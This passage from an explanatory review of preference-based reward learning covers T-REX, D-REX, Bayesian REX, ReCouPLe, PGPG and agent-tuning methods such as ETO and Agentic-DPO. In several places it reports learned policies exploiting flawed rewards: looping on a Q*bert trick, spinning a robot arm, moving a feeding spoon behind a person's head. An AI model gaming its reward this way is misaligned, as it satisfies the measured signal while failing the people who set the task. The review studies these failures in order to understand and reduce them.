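In Pong, the first player to reach 21 points wins. T-REX's demonstrations were all losses, the narrowest by six points. The weakest players lose 21 points quickly, while better ones return more balls and lose more slowly, so among losing players a longer game is usually a better one. The relation reverses among players who can win, because the best of them win quickly. This would explain why the T-REX reward favoured long, indecisive games, which Brown and colleagues describe as overfitting to the weak demonstrations. The policy's average score of −2 is what one would expect from such a reward.

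D-REX also failed in Pong, although its demonstrator won on average. Brown and colleagues covered small patches of the screen and measured how much the reward network's prediction changed. The ball and paddles affected the prediction, but so did some visual artefacts outside the playing field, which have nothing to do with winning.

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour while a snake called Coily chases the player. The T-REX policy earned its huge score by repeatedly luring Coily over the edge, and the D-REX policy used a loophole that Brown and colleagues say gives almost unlimited points. Both policies score far higher than the demonstrator, but someone who wanted an agent to clear one level after another might not call this better play.

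The policy may have used the trick because getting rid of Coily keeps the player alive, not because the learned reward favoured the trick itself. When rewards are positive, every extra step adds to the total. Among the frames Brown and colleagues examined, the T-REX network gave its highest reward to one from the second level, which suggests that it had learned something about progress. If survival explains the behaviour, it was luck that the game also awards points for the trick. A robot that found a similar way to prolong its task might achieve nothing.

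### What a constant reward can do

Brown and colleagues trained a survival policy, which gets a reward of 1 per step, to test whether positive rewards alone could explain D-REX's Atari results. It beat D-REX in Pong and reached about three quarters of D-REX's score in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, and 56% in Space Invaders. It also beat the best of D-REX's demonstrations in three of the seven games without using any demonstrations.

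Brown and colleagues conclude that D-REX learned more than a bonus for staying alive, because it succeeded in Enduro and Seaquest, where the survival policy failed. They are right, but the comparison is a little unfair, because D-REX could learn exactly what the survival policy lacked in those two games from its "do nothing" recordings. T-REX had no such recordings and still beat its best demonstration in both games, so its results are better evidence that an agent can learn more than survival from a ranking.

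### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

People discovered the Atari cases by looking at odd results. Tien, He and colleagues, including Daniel Brown of T-REX, studied the problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). In Reacher, one of their three main tasks, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm.

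For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and ran it at six noise levels, from no random actions to only random actions. They then compared every pair of runs by true return. The largest dataset had 324 runs, or 52,326 pairs. These conditions are much easier than those T-REX and D-REX were designed for, because the labels are all correct and the data include expert runs.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned return, policy trained on it | Learned return, policy trained on true reward |
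|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The learned rewards ordered over 90% of unseen pairs correctly but trained poor policies. Reinforcement learning was not at fault, because in every task the policy trained on the learned reward earned more of that reward than the successful policy did, as the last two columns show.

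In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but the learned reward depended on the *signed* difference in their positions. Suppose the spoon is 5 cm in front of the mouth. Both rewards might be −5 there and rise to 0 as the spoon reaches the mouth. If the spoon continues to 20 cm behind the mouth, the true reward falls to −20, but the learned reward rises to +20. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached from the front, where the two rewards agree. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

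In Reacher, fast-moving arms were slightly more common in the better training runs, so the reward network learned a small positive weight on speed. The policy then folded the arm and spun it much faster than in any training run, so even this small weight produced a large reward. When the arm wasn't spinning, the network correctly ranked runs with a folded arm below runs that touched the target.

### What made the problem better or worse

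More data helped mainly in feeding, one of the three tasks, where success rose from 5.7% to 43.7% and then 60.3% as the number of pairs grew from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326. Over the same range, success rose only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0 to 1.3% in itch scratching. All the pairs in a task came from runs generated in the same way, so adding more did little to cover unusual situations such as a spoon behind the head.

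HalfCheetah was a partial exception. With 780 pairs, the learned reward gave the weak policy trained on it a higher return than the expert, but with 52,326 pairs it correctly gave the expert a much higher return. The policy trained on that reward still did badly, which Tien and colleagues attribute this time to reinforcement learning. They point out that the true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs. This dependence on speed may also be why T-REX and D-REX did so well on HalfCheetah, and it makes the task a poor guide to harder ones.

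Tien and colleagues then changed the reward network's inputs. Removing *distractors*, inputs such as joint angles that don't affect the true reward, greatly improved the Reacher policy. It didn't help in feeding, because the misleading input there is the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the network needs. Removing relevant inputs did more damage. When the reward network had no information about the food, success in feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. (The 97.3% is well above the 60.3% in the table, so results for this task depend heavily on the set-up.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so that information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

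In the itch-scratching task, a scratch requires contact, movement from the last point of contact and limited force, all at once. The network never learned to detect this combination, although its inputs contained the necessary information, even with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

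Label errors made the policies much worse. One simulated judge followed the Bradley-Terry model and mislabelled under 3% of pairs, far fewer than the 15% that T-REX tolerated in Hopper. The learned rewards still had high accuracy on unseen pairs, and training on one with 99.5% accuracy produced a worse policy than training on another with 98.5%. Most users would test a reward on ranked pairs held back from training, but a reward that fails can score very well on that test.

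Testing a learned reward on held-back pairs can miss errors because those pairs resemble the training pairs, while the policy visits different states. Tien and colleagues measured this with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two rewards are equivalent. A larger network's learned reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on states from the training runs (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on states the policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

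To keep the policy in familiar states, Tien and colleagues trained a second network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward, but the policies learned to exploit this network too and did even worse. The researchers also tried collecting preference labels during training, which had corrected exploits in Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. In each of 50 rounds, they added ten runs by the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original data, and continued training, but the policies still performed poorly. Tien and colleagues describe this as a preliminary exploration, so it doesn't overturn the Atari result, but it shows that correcting a reward during training may not be enough.

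Even a correct reward wouldn't remove the danger completely. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* gives the example of CoinRun, a game where the coin is always at the right end of the level during training. An agent rewarded for reaching the coin can learn to run right instead, and it will keep doing so if the coin is somewhere else.

### Keeping many rewards instead of one

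The three rewards in the Breakout example fit the ranking equally well, but T-REX returns only one. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* introduced a method, Bayesian REX, that keeps a large sample of the rewards that fit. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the demonstrations to turn each state into 64 features. Besides the T-REX loss, the network learns to predict the next state, the action between two states and the time between two states, and to reconstruct the screen. These tasks encourage it to keep information that the ranking alone might not require.
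2. Freeze the network, so that a reward is just a list of 64 weights $w$, and add up the features in each demonstration $i$ to get its totals $\Phi_i$.
3. Draw 200,000 lists of weights at random, in proportion to how well they explain the ranking.
4. Run the policy in question, measure its average feature totals, and multiply them by each list of weights. This gives 200,000 estimates of the policy's return.

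In step 3, the probability of a list of weights is

$$P(w \mid \text{ranking}) \propto P(w) \prod_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \frac{e^{\beta w \cdot \Phi_j}}{e^{\beta w \cdot \Phi_i} + e^{\beta w \cdot \Phi_j}}$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability before seeing the ranking and $\beta$ expresses how far to trust the ranking. Each fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability for one pair. Because the feature totals never change, checking a new list takes only a few multiplications, and a laptop can draw 100,000 lists in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to train a policy for every reward it considers, which for Atari takes over ten hours per reward.

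The 5th percentile of the estimates is a 95%-confidence lower bound on the policy's return. Suppose 90% of the sampled rewards give a stalling policy a return of 200 and the other 10% give it −1,000, while all of them give ordinary play a return of 60. Stalling has the higher average, 80, but its 5th percentile is −1,000, compared with 60 for ordinary play, so ordinary play ranks higher on the lower bound. The 95% confidence level depends on how reliable the features and the Bradley-Terry model are.

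On small grid worlds, where the standard Bayesian method is feasible, whether it or Bayesian REX did better depended on the demonstrations. With more than five flawed but ranked demonstrations, Bayesian REX did about as well as the standard method did with the same number of optimal ones. When both had flawed demonstrations, Bayesian REX was always significantly better, even against a version of the standard method that could use labels for good and bad demonstrations. With more than five optimal demonstrations and no ranking, the standard method did clearly better than Bayesian REX, which had to make its own ranking by placing random behaviour below the demonstrations.

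The Atari tests compared partly trained policies with one that does nothing. The table also includes the policy trained on the most probable reward in Breakout.

| Game and policy | Game score | Average estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, weakest partly trained | 481 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Beam Rider, strongest partly trained | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
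| Breakout, weakest partly trained | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Breakout, strongest partly trained | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, trained on most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |

In Beam Rider, the inactive policy survived for nearly 100,000 steps and had the highest average estimate, but its lower bound revealed the problem. The bound was much less useful in Breakout, where it put the inactive policy slightly above the weakest active one and gave by far the worst value to the policy that played best. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so no recording showed what happens when a player reaches the upper rows of bricks, and some of the sampled rewards penalised reaching them. A low bound shows that the rankings leave a policy's value uncertain, but not whether the policy is unusually good or unusually bad.

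A person can resolve that doubt by watching the policies. The Bayesian REX paper added one recording of each of the two doubtful Breakout policies, ranked the good one above all twelve demonstrations and the inactive one below them, and drew new samples. The good policy's bound rose to 289.1, the highest of all, and the inactive one's fell to −13.5, the lowest. The two extra rankings were enough because they addressed what the original twelve demonstrations had left unclear.

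The developers also recorded themselves playing Beam Rider in four ways, for 1,000 steps each so that survival time could not affect the ranking. The lower bound was 5.8 for good play, 4.5 for bad play, 2.4 for a player who pretended to fight but tried to miss, and 0.8 for one who flew into enemy fire, which matches the order of the game scores. In Enduro, the bounds also ranked four driving styles sensibly, but all four bounds were negative, from −113 for good driving to −214 for ramming other cars. The bounds are therefore useful for comparing policies, but a user can't rely on zero as the cutoff for accepting one.

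### Adding reasons to preferences

Bayesian REX can show that a ranking doesn't settle whether bricks or survival matters, but a person could say which one does in a sentence. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) introduced ReCouPLe, a method in which each comparison comes with a short reason, such as "because it avoids collisions".

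A frozen language model turns the reason into a list of numbers $\psi$, which is a direction in a space of features. It also turns a description of the task into a list $\theta$. A trainable network turns each trajectory into a list $\phi$ in the same space, and the return is $\phi \cdot \theta$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

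Suppose a robot should pick up the larger of two cubes. The first feature represents size, the second represents colour, and the reason points along the first. Let $\theta = (1,1)$, with $\phi = (3,2)$ for the preferred trajectory and $(1,0)$ for the other. The returns are 5 and 1, and size accounts for only half of the gap. ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the size part alone, 3 against 1. Its stricter version also penalises the squared difference in the remainder, here $(2-0)^2 = 4$. Training therefore reduces the role of colour. A looser version requires only that the gap along the reason exceed the gap in the remainder, which suits trajectories that differ in several ways.

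The main test used simulated tasks in which the larger cube always had the same colour during training. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and counted how often the learned reward still gave the higher return to the trajectory with the larger cube. The table shows results for training on two tasks together, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Picking, from object positions | Placing, from object positions | Picking, from images | Pushing, from images |
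|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 60.0% | 82.0% | 16.7% | 67.3% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0% | 94.0% | 70.7% | 98.7% |

An accuracy of 16.7% is far below chance, so the preference-only reward mostly tracked colour. With four tasks, the strict version reached at least 96% on images in every task. Policies trained on its rewards also succeeded more often than those trained on the preference-only reward. But when the network used object positions and trained on four tasks, the preference-only reward was slightly better at pulling, by 90.7% to 86.0%.

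Not every comparison needs a reason. Accuracy at picking from object positions was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. Doubling the comparisons to 2,000 per task raised it to 91.3%, whereas methods without this split improved little with more data. In another experiment, the background colour indicated the better trajectory during training and the worse one in the test. The looser version scored 79.3% and 90.0% on two tasks, compared with 36.7% and 22.7% for preferences alone.

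These gains are large, but a program, rather than people, wrote the reasons in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. It used the true reward or the known size of the cubes, so every reason named something that counted towards the reward. In the cube tasks, the main experiment used the same reason for every pair. Real users may give vague reasons or leave out the most important one, and the strict version would then penalise differences it should learn from. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons may be noisy or costly to collect, and all their tests were in simulation. A reason also helps only with features that someone thinks to mention. The person ranking the feeding robot's runs would probably say that the spoon got closer to the mouth, but that reason fits both the right reward and the one that sends the spoon past the mouth.

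## Preferences built from demonstrations in current robots and language-model agents

T-REX and D-REX learn a reward and then search for a policy that scores highly on it, but many current methods use neither a reward network nor a search. They start with a policy that already succeeds some of the time after imitation learning, and adjust its action probabilities directly to favour the better of two recorded segments. The preferences often come from demonstrations that nobody has ranked.

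### Tuning a policy without a reward network

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used method of this kind in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. They question the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher return. Suppose the reward is 1 when the mug stands on the shelf and 0 before that. In two clips the mug never reaches the shelf, but in the first it moves closer and in the second it moves away. Both clips have a return of 0, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

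Hejna and colleagues assume instead that people compare *regret*, which is how much future return each action gives up compared with the best action in that state. The negative of regret is the *optimal advantage*, $A^*(s,a)$. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where a policy earns a bonus for keeping some randomness, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

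where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The log-probability of an action can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the policy itself becomes the network that learns from the preferences. For a pretrained policy, the loss on one pair of segments is usually

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L}\gamma^t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+)} - \sum_{t=1}^{L}\gamma^t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)}\right]\right)$$

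Its terms work as follows:

- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the pretrained one. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if training has made a recorded action more likely.
- The plus signs mark the preferred segment and the minus signs the rejected one. Each sum runs over the $L$ steps of a segment, and the discount $\gamma$ gives later steps slightly less weight.
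- $\alpha$ now controls how far the policy moves from the pretrained one. With a larger $\alpha$, a smaller change in probability is enough to satisfy the loss.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

The basic version by Hejna and colleagues has no reference policy and uses $\log \pi_\theta$ alone.

Suppose each segment has two steps, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, and the pretrained policy gives every recorded action a probability of 0.5. Both sums start at zero, so the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If training raises the preferred actions to 0.6 and lowers the rejected ones to 0.4, the sums become 0.36 and −0.45 and the loss falls to 0.37.

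But the loss depends only on the difference between the sums. If the probability of the preferred actions falls to 0.4 and that of the rejected ones to 0.1, the loss is only 0.06, even though the policy now takes the preferred actions less often. The lost probability goes to actions that appear in neither segment. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that many policies can fit a finite dataset equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data, and describe conservative versions of the method to counter this.

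The method provably recovers the optimal policy when given unlimited preferences that follow the regret model. The policy it learns from less data is also provably optimal for some reward, but this is a weak guarantee because the reward could be the wrong one. In simulated manipulation tasks with camera images, the method matched earlier approaches based on reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times faster and needed a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it beat them on five of six tasks.

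Without the search, the policy has less opportunity to discover new behaviour. T-REX trained its policies by trial and error, and they found ways of playing that no demonstration contained. This loss only changes how likely the policy is to repeat recorded actions, so any new behaviour has to come from the network's generalisation. Like D-REX, the method needs recorded actions, and it can still learn spurious features that happen to distinguish the preferred segments.

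### Labels from progress along a demonstration

Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) use this loss in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*. Their method, PGPG, starts with a robot policy that succeeds about 40% of the time, 500 recordings of its attempts and about 120 human demonstrations per task. It then builds preferences without human judges:

1. Compare each frame of a recording with a demonstration, and estimate how much of the demonstration the robot has completed in the right order.
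2. Score each segment by how much this progress increases between its start and its end.
3. Do this for 10 to 40 demonstrations, depending on the task, and keep the segment's highest score.
4. Draw random pairs of segments and prefer the one with the higher score. Discard pairs whose scores are too close.
5. Fine-tune the policy on the remaining pairs.

For step 1, a pretrained image network turns each frame into a list of numbers. The similarity $P_{t,j}$ between the robot's frame $t$ and the demonstration's frame $j$ lies between 0 and 1. PGPG then computes a *coverage* $C_{t,j}$, which measures how well the robot has matched the first $j$ frames in order by time $t$:

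$$C_{t,j} = \max\{C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}P_{t,j}\}$$

If the demonstration has $n$ frames, the robot's progress at time $t$ is $C_{t,n-1}P_{t,n}$. Suppose a demonstration's three frames show the gripper at the mug, the mug in the air and the mug on the shelf. A robot that matches them in order with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 ends with progress of 0.65. If another robot gets the mug to the shelf by a route whose similarity to the middle frame never exceeds 0.2, its progress is only 0.16.

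Coverage never falls over time, but the last factor depends on the current frame, so the score drops if the robot takes the mug off the shelf again. Luu and colleagues write that progress never falls, but this drop is useful because it gives a negative gain to a segment in which the robot undoes its work.

Step 2 prevents PGPG from rewarding a segment for where it starts. Suppose progress rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in one segment and from 0.8 to 0.85 in another. Adding up the progress at every frame would rank the second higher because the task was nearly finished when that segment began. PGPG ranks the first higher because its gain is 0.4, compared with 0.05 for the second. Comparing gains also fits the regret model. If progress equalled the return that the best policy could still earn from each state, and no reward arrived during the segment, the gain would equal the sum of the advantages, apart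 from the effects of discounting and random transitions.

Taking the highest score in step 3 avoids penalising a robot for following one valid strategy when another demonstrator used a different one. The robot can also follow one demonstrator early in the task and another later. Replacing the highest score with an average over demonstrations reduced success from 96.7% to 90.7% at lifting a cube, and from 72.0% to 52.7% at placing a square nut on a rod.

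Raising the threshold in step 4 makes the labels more accurate but leaves fewer pairs. When Luu and colleagues compared the labels with true ones, a threshold of 0.95 made them almost perfectly accurate but left so few pairs that performance dropped sharply. A threshold of 0.6 produced the best policies. A user without true labels can't tune the threshold this way, so in the main experiments Luu and colleagues tried 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and used the highest that left at least 1,000 pairs for the two easiest tasks and 5,000 for the others.

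Step 5 also needs adjusting because these policies generate actions by gradually turning random noise into a movement, which makes exact action probabilities hard to compute. Luu and colleagues instead measure how well the network predicts the steps from noise to a recorded action. They treat the action as having become more likely if the network's error is lower than the pretrained policy's.

### How well the progress labels work

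The main experiments use Robomimic, a benchmark with five simulated tasks. Besides the cube and nut tasks, the robot has to move a can between bins, pass a hammer from one arm to another, and assemble a frame and hang a wrench on it. The table gives success rates, averaged over three training runs, for different ways of labelling the same kind of data. CLIP and S3D compare images or video with a written description of the task. Robometer is a *progress reward model*, a large network that estimates from video how far a robot has got with its task.

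| Source of the labels | Lift | Can | Square | Transport | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained policy) | 44.0% | 42.7% | 39.3% | about 40% | about 40% |
| CLIP | 36.0% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 21.3% | 30.7% |
| S3D | 53.3% | 60.0% | 62.8% | 26.7% | 54.0% |
| Robometer | 38.7% | 85.3% | 40.0% | 28.0% | 31.3% |
| Progress added up over the segment | 32.0% | 70.7% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 41.3% |
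| PGPG (gain in progress) | 96.7% | 89.3% | 72.0% | 58.7% | 56.0% |

PGPG averages 74.5% when it measures the gain and 46.7% when it adds up the progress scores instead, so the method depends on measuring the gain. Poor labels can also make a policy worse than it was before fine-tuning, which happened with four of the methods on at least one task.

Luu and colleagues also trained policies on labels computed from the benchmark's true reward. PGPG matched these policies on the three tasks where the reward measures partial progress, except with one of two policy types on Square. It beat them on Transport and Tool Hang, where the reward measures only success. Most segments of those two tasks contain no success, so labels based on the reward can't distinguish between them. The results show that a success signal is a poor basis for comparing short segments. The experiments used no human labels,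 so they don't show how PGPG compares with careful human judgment.

In a separate test, Luu and colleagues applied PGPG to GR00T N1.7, a *vision-language-action model* with 3 billion parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They had only five demonstrations and 20 robot attempts for each of ten tasks, and compared only segments that started at nearly the same level of progress. PGPG raised average success from 50.5% to 72.1%. Training the model to imitate the demonstrations and the robot's successful attempts raised it to 64.8%, although this method used the simulator's success signal, which PGPG didn't have. Neither method improved success at putting two coffee pots on a stove, a task the robot had failed in all 20 attempts.

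### Can the robot outperform its experts?

D-REX assumes that less random behaviour is better, while PGPG assumes that progress like the expert's is better and so depends more closely on what the expert did. The mug operator, for example, lifts the mug first and then slides it sideways. A robot that moved the mug diagonally would never closely match the frames at the top of the lift, so its measured progress would be lower unless another demonstration took the diagonal. D-REX can also reward the operator's longer path, but its policy is free to abandon it.

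PGPG allows a robot to become faster than its demonstrators. All segments in a task have the same length, so one that covers more of the task gets a larger gain, and the robot's segment can be preferred over the expert's. Luu and colleagues use the shortest demonstrations as references, which also encourages speed. This effectively ranks demonstrations by duration, although they don't describe it that way.

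Whether this happens in practice is unknown, because the paper reports the robot's success rate but not its speed, and doesn't compare the robot with the demonstrators. Success rates of 56% and 59% on the two hardest tasks suggest that matching a competent operator is still the more immediate goal. The paper also notes that the method may misjudge tasks that require backtracking, such as moving an object out of the way and returning it later.

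### Labels from vision-language models

A large model that processes video and text could label preferences for a new task without a demonstration of it. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on 45 simulated manipulation tasks. A script performed each task at three levels: competently with slight noise, competently but stopping halfway, and with random actions. These levels ranked the videos without human labels, much as the noise levels do in D-REX. The model was also trained to rank a video of the instructed task above a video of a different task, and to score two videos of the wrong task equally.

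On five tasks the model had not trained on, its labels agreed with those computed from the true reward in 97.4% of cases on average. Agreement ranged from 93% for pressing a button to 100% for closing a door or a tap. It was still 97.0% when the instruction named the wrong colour for an object. Liu and colleagues regard this as good generalisation, but it also suggests that the model ignores colour, which would be a problem if the robot had to choose between a red mug and a blue one.

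They then trained policies with 100 labels per task. With contrastive preference learning, the average success rate was 83.8% for the model's labels and 78.0% for the true ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the simulator's reward doesn't always represent the goal accurately. The results were identical on the two tasks where the labels agreed completely, so the whole difference comes from the other tasks, where between two and seven labels differed on each. With another algorithm, changing seven labels raised success at pressing a button from 72.6% to 90.1%. With so few labels having this much effect, a different sample of 100 pairs might have favored the true labels.

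Accurate labels didn't always produce the best policy either. On the tap-closing task, perfectly accurate labels led to 51.1% success with that algorithm, while labels from LIV, an older vision-language model, led to 62.3%.

Newer progress reward models are larger and aim to work across many robots and tasks. Luu and colleagues cite the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward as an example and warn that such models can hallucinate or generalise poorly to unfamiliar tasks. Of these models, they tested only Robometer, which took about 31 times as long as PGPG to score a recording. Its results in the table above support the warning: it nearly matched PGPG on Can, but the other four policies either did not improve or got worse.

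A separate scorer can also guide a policy while it acts. *JevVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pretrained policy fixed and trains a network with about 80,000 parameters to evaluate its proposed actions. The network chooses among the proposals or adjusts a movement slightly to improve its score. Depending on the data available, the network learns from the outcomes of executed actions, from expert corrections or from an action's closeness to the demonstrator's. This method raised success rates by 1.28 to 2.31 percentage points on five benchmarks. These gains are much smaller than PGPG's, but the benchmarks and starting policies were different. When closeness to the demonstrator is the only guide, the network cannot identify actions better than the demonstrator's.

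### People who choose what to judge

Human judges are still useful when success involves more than finishing the task. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, people compare two full recordings separately on each quality they care about, and for some tasks they name the qualities themselves. A "preference" in this paper is a judgement that one attempt is better, whereas in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* it is a command.

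The method keeps a separate reward model but uses no reinforcement learning. A vision-language model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns to score a recording on any named quality. The policy then learns to reproduce all the recordings, good and bad, with their scores written into its instructions. When the robot is in use, the operator asks for high scores. The robot can also make new recordings for people to judge in later rounds, which is a slower version of the online labelling loop. In the shorts-folding task, people first judged whether each fold happened, then judged wrinkles and alignment once the robot could fold.

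The four real-robot tasks each used between 239 and 325 pairs of recordings. In the toast task, people made 1,477 judgements about 295 pairs, using 41 different names for qualities. Each judgement took a little over half as long as a single overall preference, because people watched the videos once and answered several questions. A pair with five judgements still takes about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one overall preference.

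The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task.

| Training method | Set the table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube into a chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation with successful robot attempts added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
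| One overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

In the fourth row, people judged several times as many pairs, to bring the number of labels close to that of the freeform method. This hardly improved the results, so the freeform method's advantage doesn't come from the number of labels. Overall preferences worked especially badly for the toast. If one robot drops the toast from a spatula and another delivers it with its bare gripper, which is unhygienic, it is hard to say which attempt was better, and the choice doesn't show why someone preferred it.

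Part of the gain depends on how the policy uses the scores. In a simulated task with two objects, the full method succeeded 84% of the time. Success fell to 18% when the same scores were averaged into one number and the policy imitated the better recordings more strongly. With a single overall preference, a policy that received the score in its instructions reached 79%, so scoring qualities separately made little difference in that task.

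In one simulated experiment, a policy also learned to place a nut on the right-hand peg faster than any demonstration had, although all the fast demonstrations used the left-hand peg. People gave separate preferences for speed and choice of peg. The trained policy succeeded every time and took an average of 253 time units, compared with 396 for a policy trained on overall preferences. It combined a speed and a destination that each appeared somewhere in the data, which is a more limited achievement than reward extrapolation to a speed that nobody had demonstrated.

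### Expert attempts against an agent's failures

A language-model agent carries out a task over many steps by calling software tools, using web pages or talking to a customer. Its trajectory is the sequence of actions it writes and the responses it receives. The usual training method is behavioural cloning on trajectories from a stronger model or a script. This teaches the agent what the expert did, but not which of its own likely mistakes to avoid.

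*Trial and Error* (2024) introduced exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO) to supply this contrast. After cloning, the agent attempts the tasks itself. ETO pairs an expert trajectory with the agent's failed attempt at the same task and trains the agent to favour the one with the higher final reward. The loss is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which, like the loss above, compares the policy with a frozen reference. The improved agent then produces new failures for the next round.

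Comparing whole trajectories makes it hard to locate a mistake, because the loss treats each trajectory as one unit. For example, an agent might shop sensibly for nine steps and then buy the wrong size. Steps identical to the expert's cancel out, but a sensible search worded differently from the expert's becomes less likely along with the wrong purchase. ETO also has to run the agent in the environment and needs a reward for the outcome.

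*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) compares single actions instead. At each step of an expert trajectory, the agent proposes four actions for the same situation. The method discards proposals that are invalid or equivalent to the expert's action, and uses the most probable of the rest as the rejected action. Training needs no environment because the agent never carries out these proposals. The method draws new rejected actions from the current agent every few updates.

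Chen and Yuille address two problems with using the preference loss alone. The expert's action can become less likely along with the rejected one, so they keep the imitation loss during preference training. The agent could also learn to prefer a particular way of writing actions instead of the right decision, so they rewrite each pair in several formats, for example with different names for the tools.

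The results are averages over three training runs. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, a model with 2 billion parameters improved from 57.1% with imitation to 90.9%. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, where the agent deals with a simulated customer, a 9-billion-parameter model rose from 21.7% to 41.4%. A reinforcement learning method that practised in the environment did about as well, at 40.0%, but needed more resources. On Mind2Web, which tests navigation of real websites, the agent got 64.4% of steps right on average across new tasks, sites and subject areas. The improvements on the first two benchmarks are large, but they are measured against imitation, so they don't show whether the agents also beat the experts they learned from.

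These preference labels depend on the expert being right. In a shop's chat, looking up an order by the customer's email address may work as well as using the order number, but Chen and Yuille's method counts any tool or argument that differs from the expert's as a mistake. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) argues that preferring the expert at every step isn't viable when the expert often fails, and notes that some earlier methods use rewards to filter out poor expert trajectories. It also warns that comparing actions at every step can produce too many pairs from the same trajectory.

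### What an expert-over-learner pair leaves out

A ranking of demonstrations shows how better attempts differ from worse ones, and a learner may be able to use that difference to improve on the best demonstration. For example, the ranking of the mug operator's three attempts suggests that finishing faster than the best attempt, which took 30 seconds, would be better still. A pair that places the 30-second attempt above the robot's latest failure only gives the robot a reason to behave more like the operator.

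Chen and Yuille's analysis shows how close training on such pairs is to imitation. Suppose an agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the expert always takes the second. Imitation changes the scores behind these probabilities in the proportions −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. Chen and Yuille prove that when preference training begins, with rejected actions drawn at random from the agent, the preference loss changes the scores in the same proportions. In practice, their method uses the agent's most probable mistake as the rejected action, which concentrates the change on errors the agent is likely to make but still trains it toward the expert's action.

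Once the learner matches the expert, both sides of each pair show the same behaviour, so the pairs provide no further training signal. If the learner then becomes faster than the expert, always preferring the expert, as LEOPARD does, gives wrong labels. Checking the outcome, as ETO does, can prevent this error if the final reward also measures speed. A reward that measures only success would give fast and slow successes the same score.

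However, expert-over-learner pairs work even when all the demonstrations are equally good, whereas T-REX needs demonstrations of differing quality to rank. They also include the learner's own mistakes, such as tossing the mug. PGPG's experiments used demonstrations both as a source of segments to compare and as the standard for scoring them. With segments from 40 demonstrations, success at lifting the cube was 95.3%. When Luu and colleagues compared only the robot's own segments, still scoring them against demonstrations, success fell to 32.7%, below the pretrained policy's 44.0%. On Can and Square, the robot's own segments alone improved the policy, to 64.7% and 51.3%, but adding the expert's segments raised success further on both.
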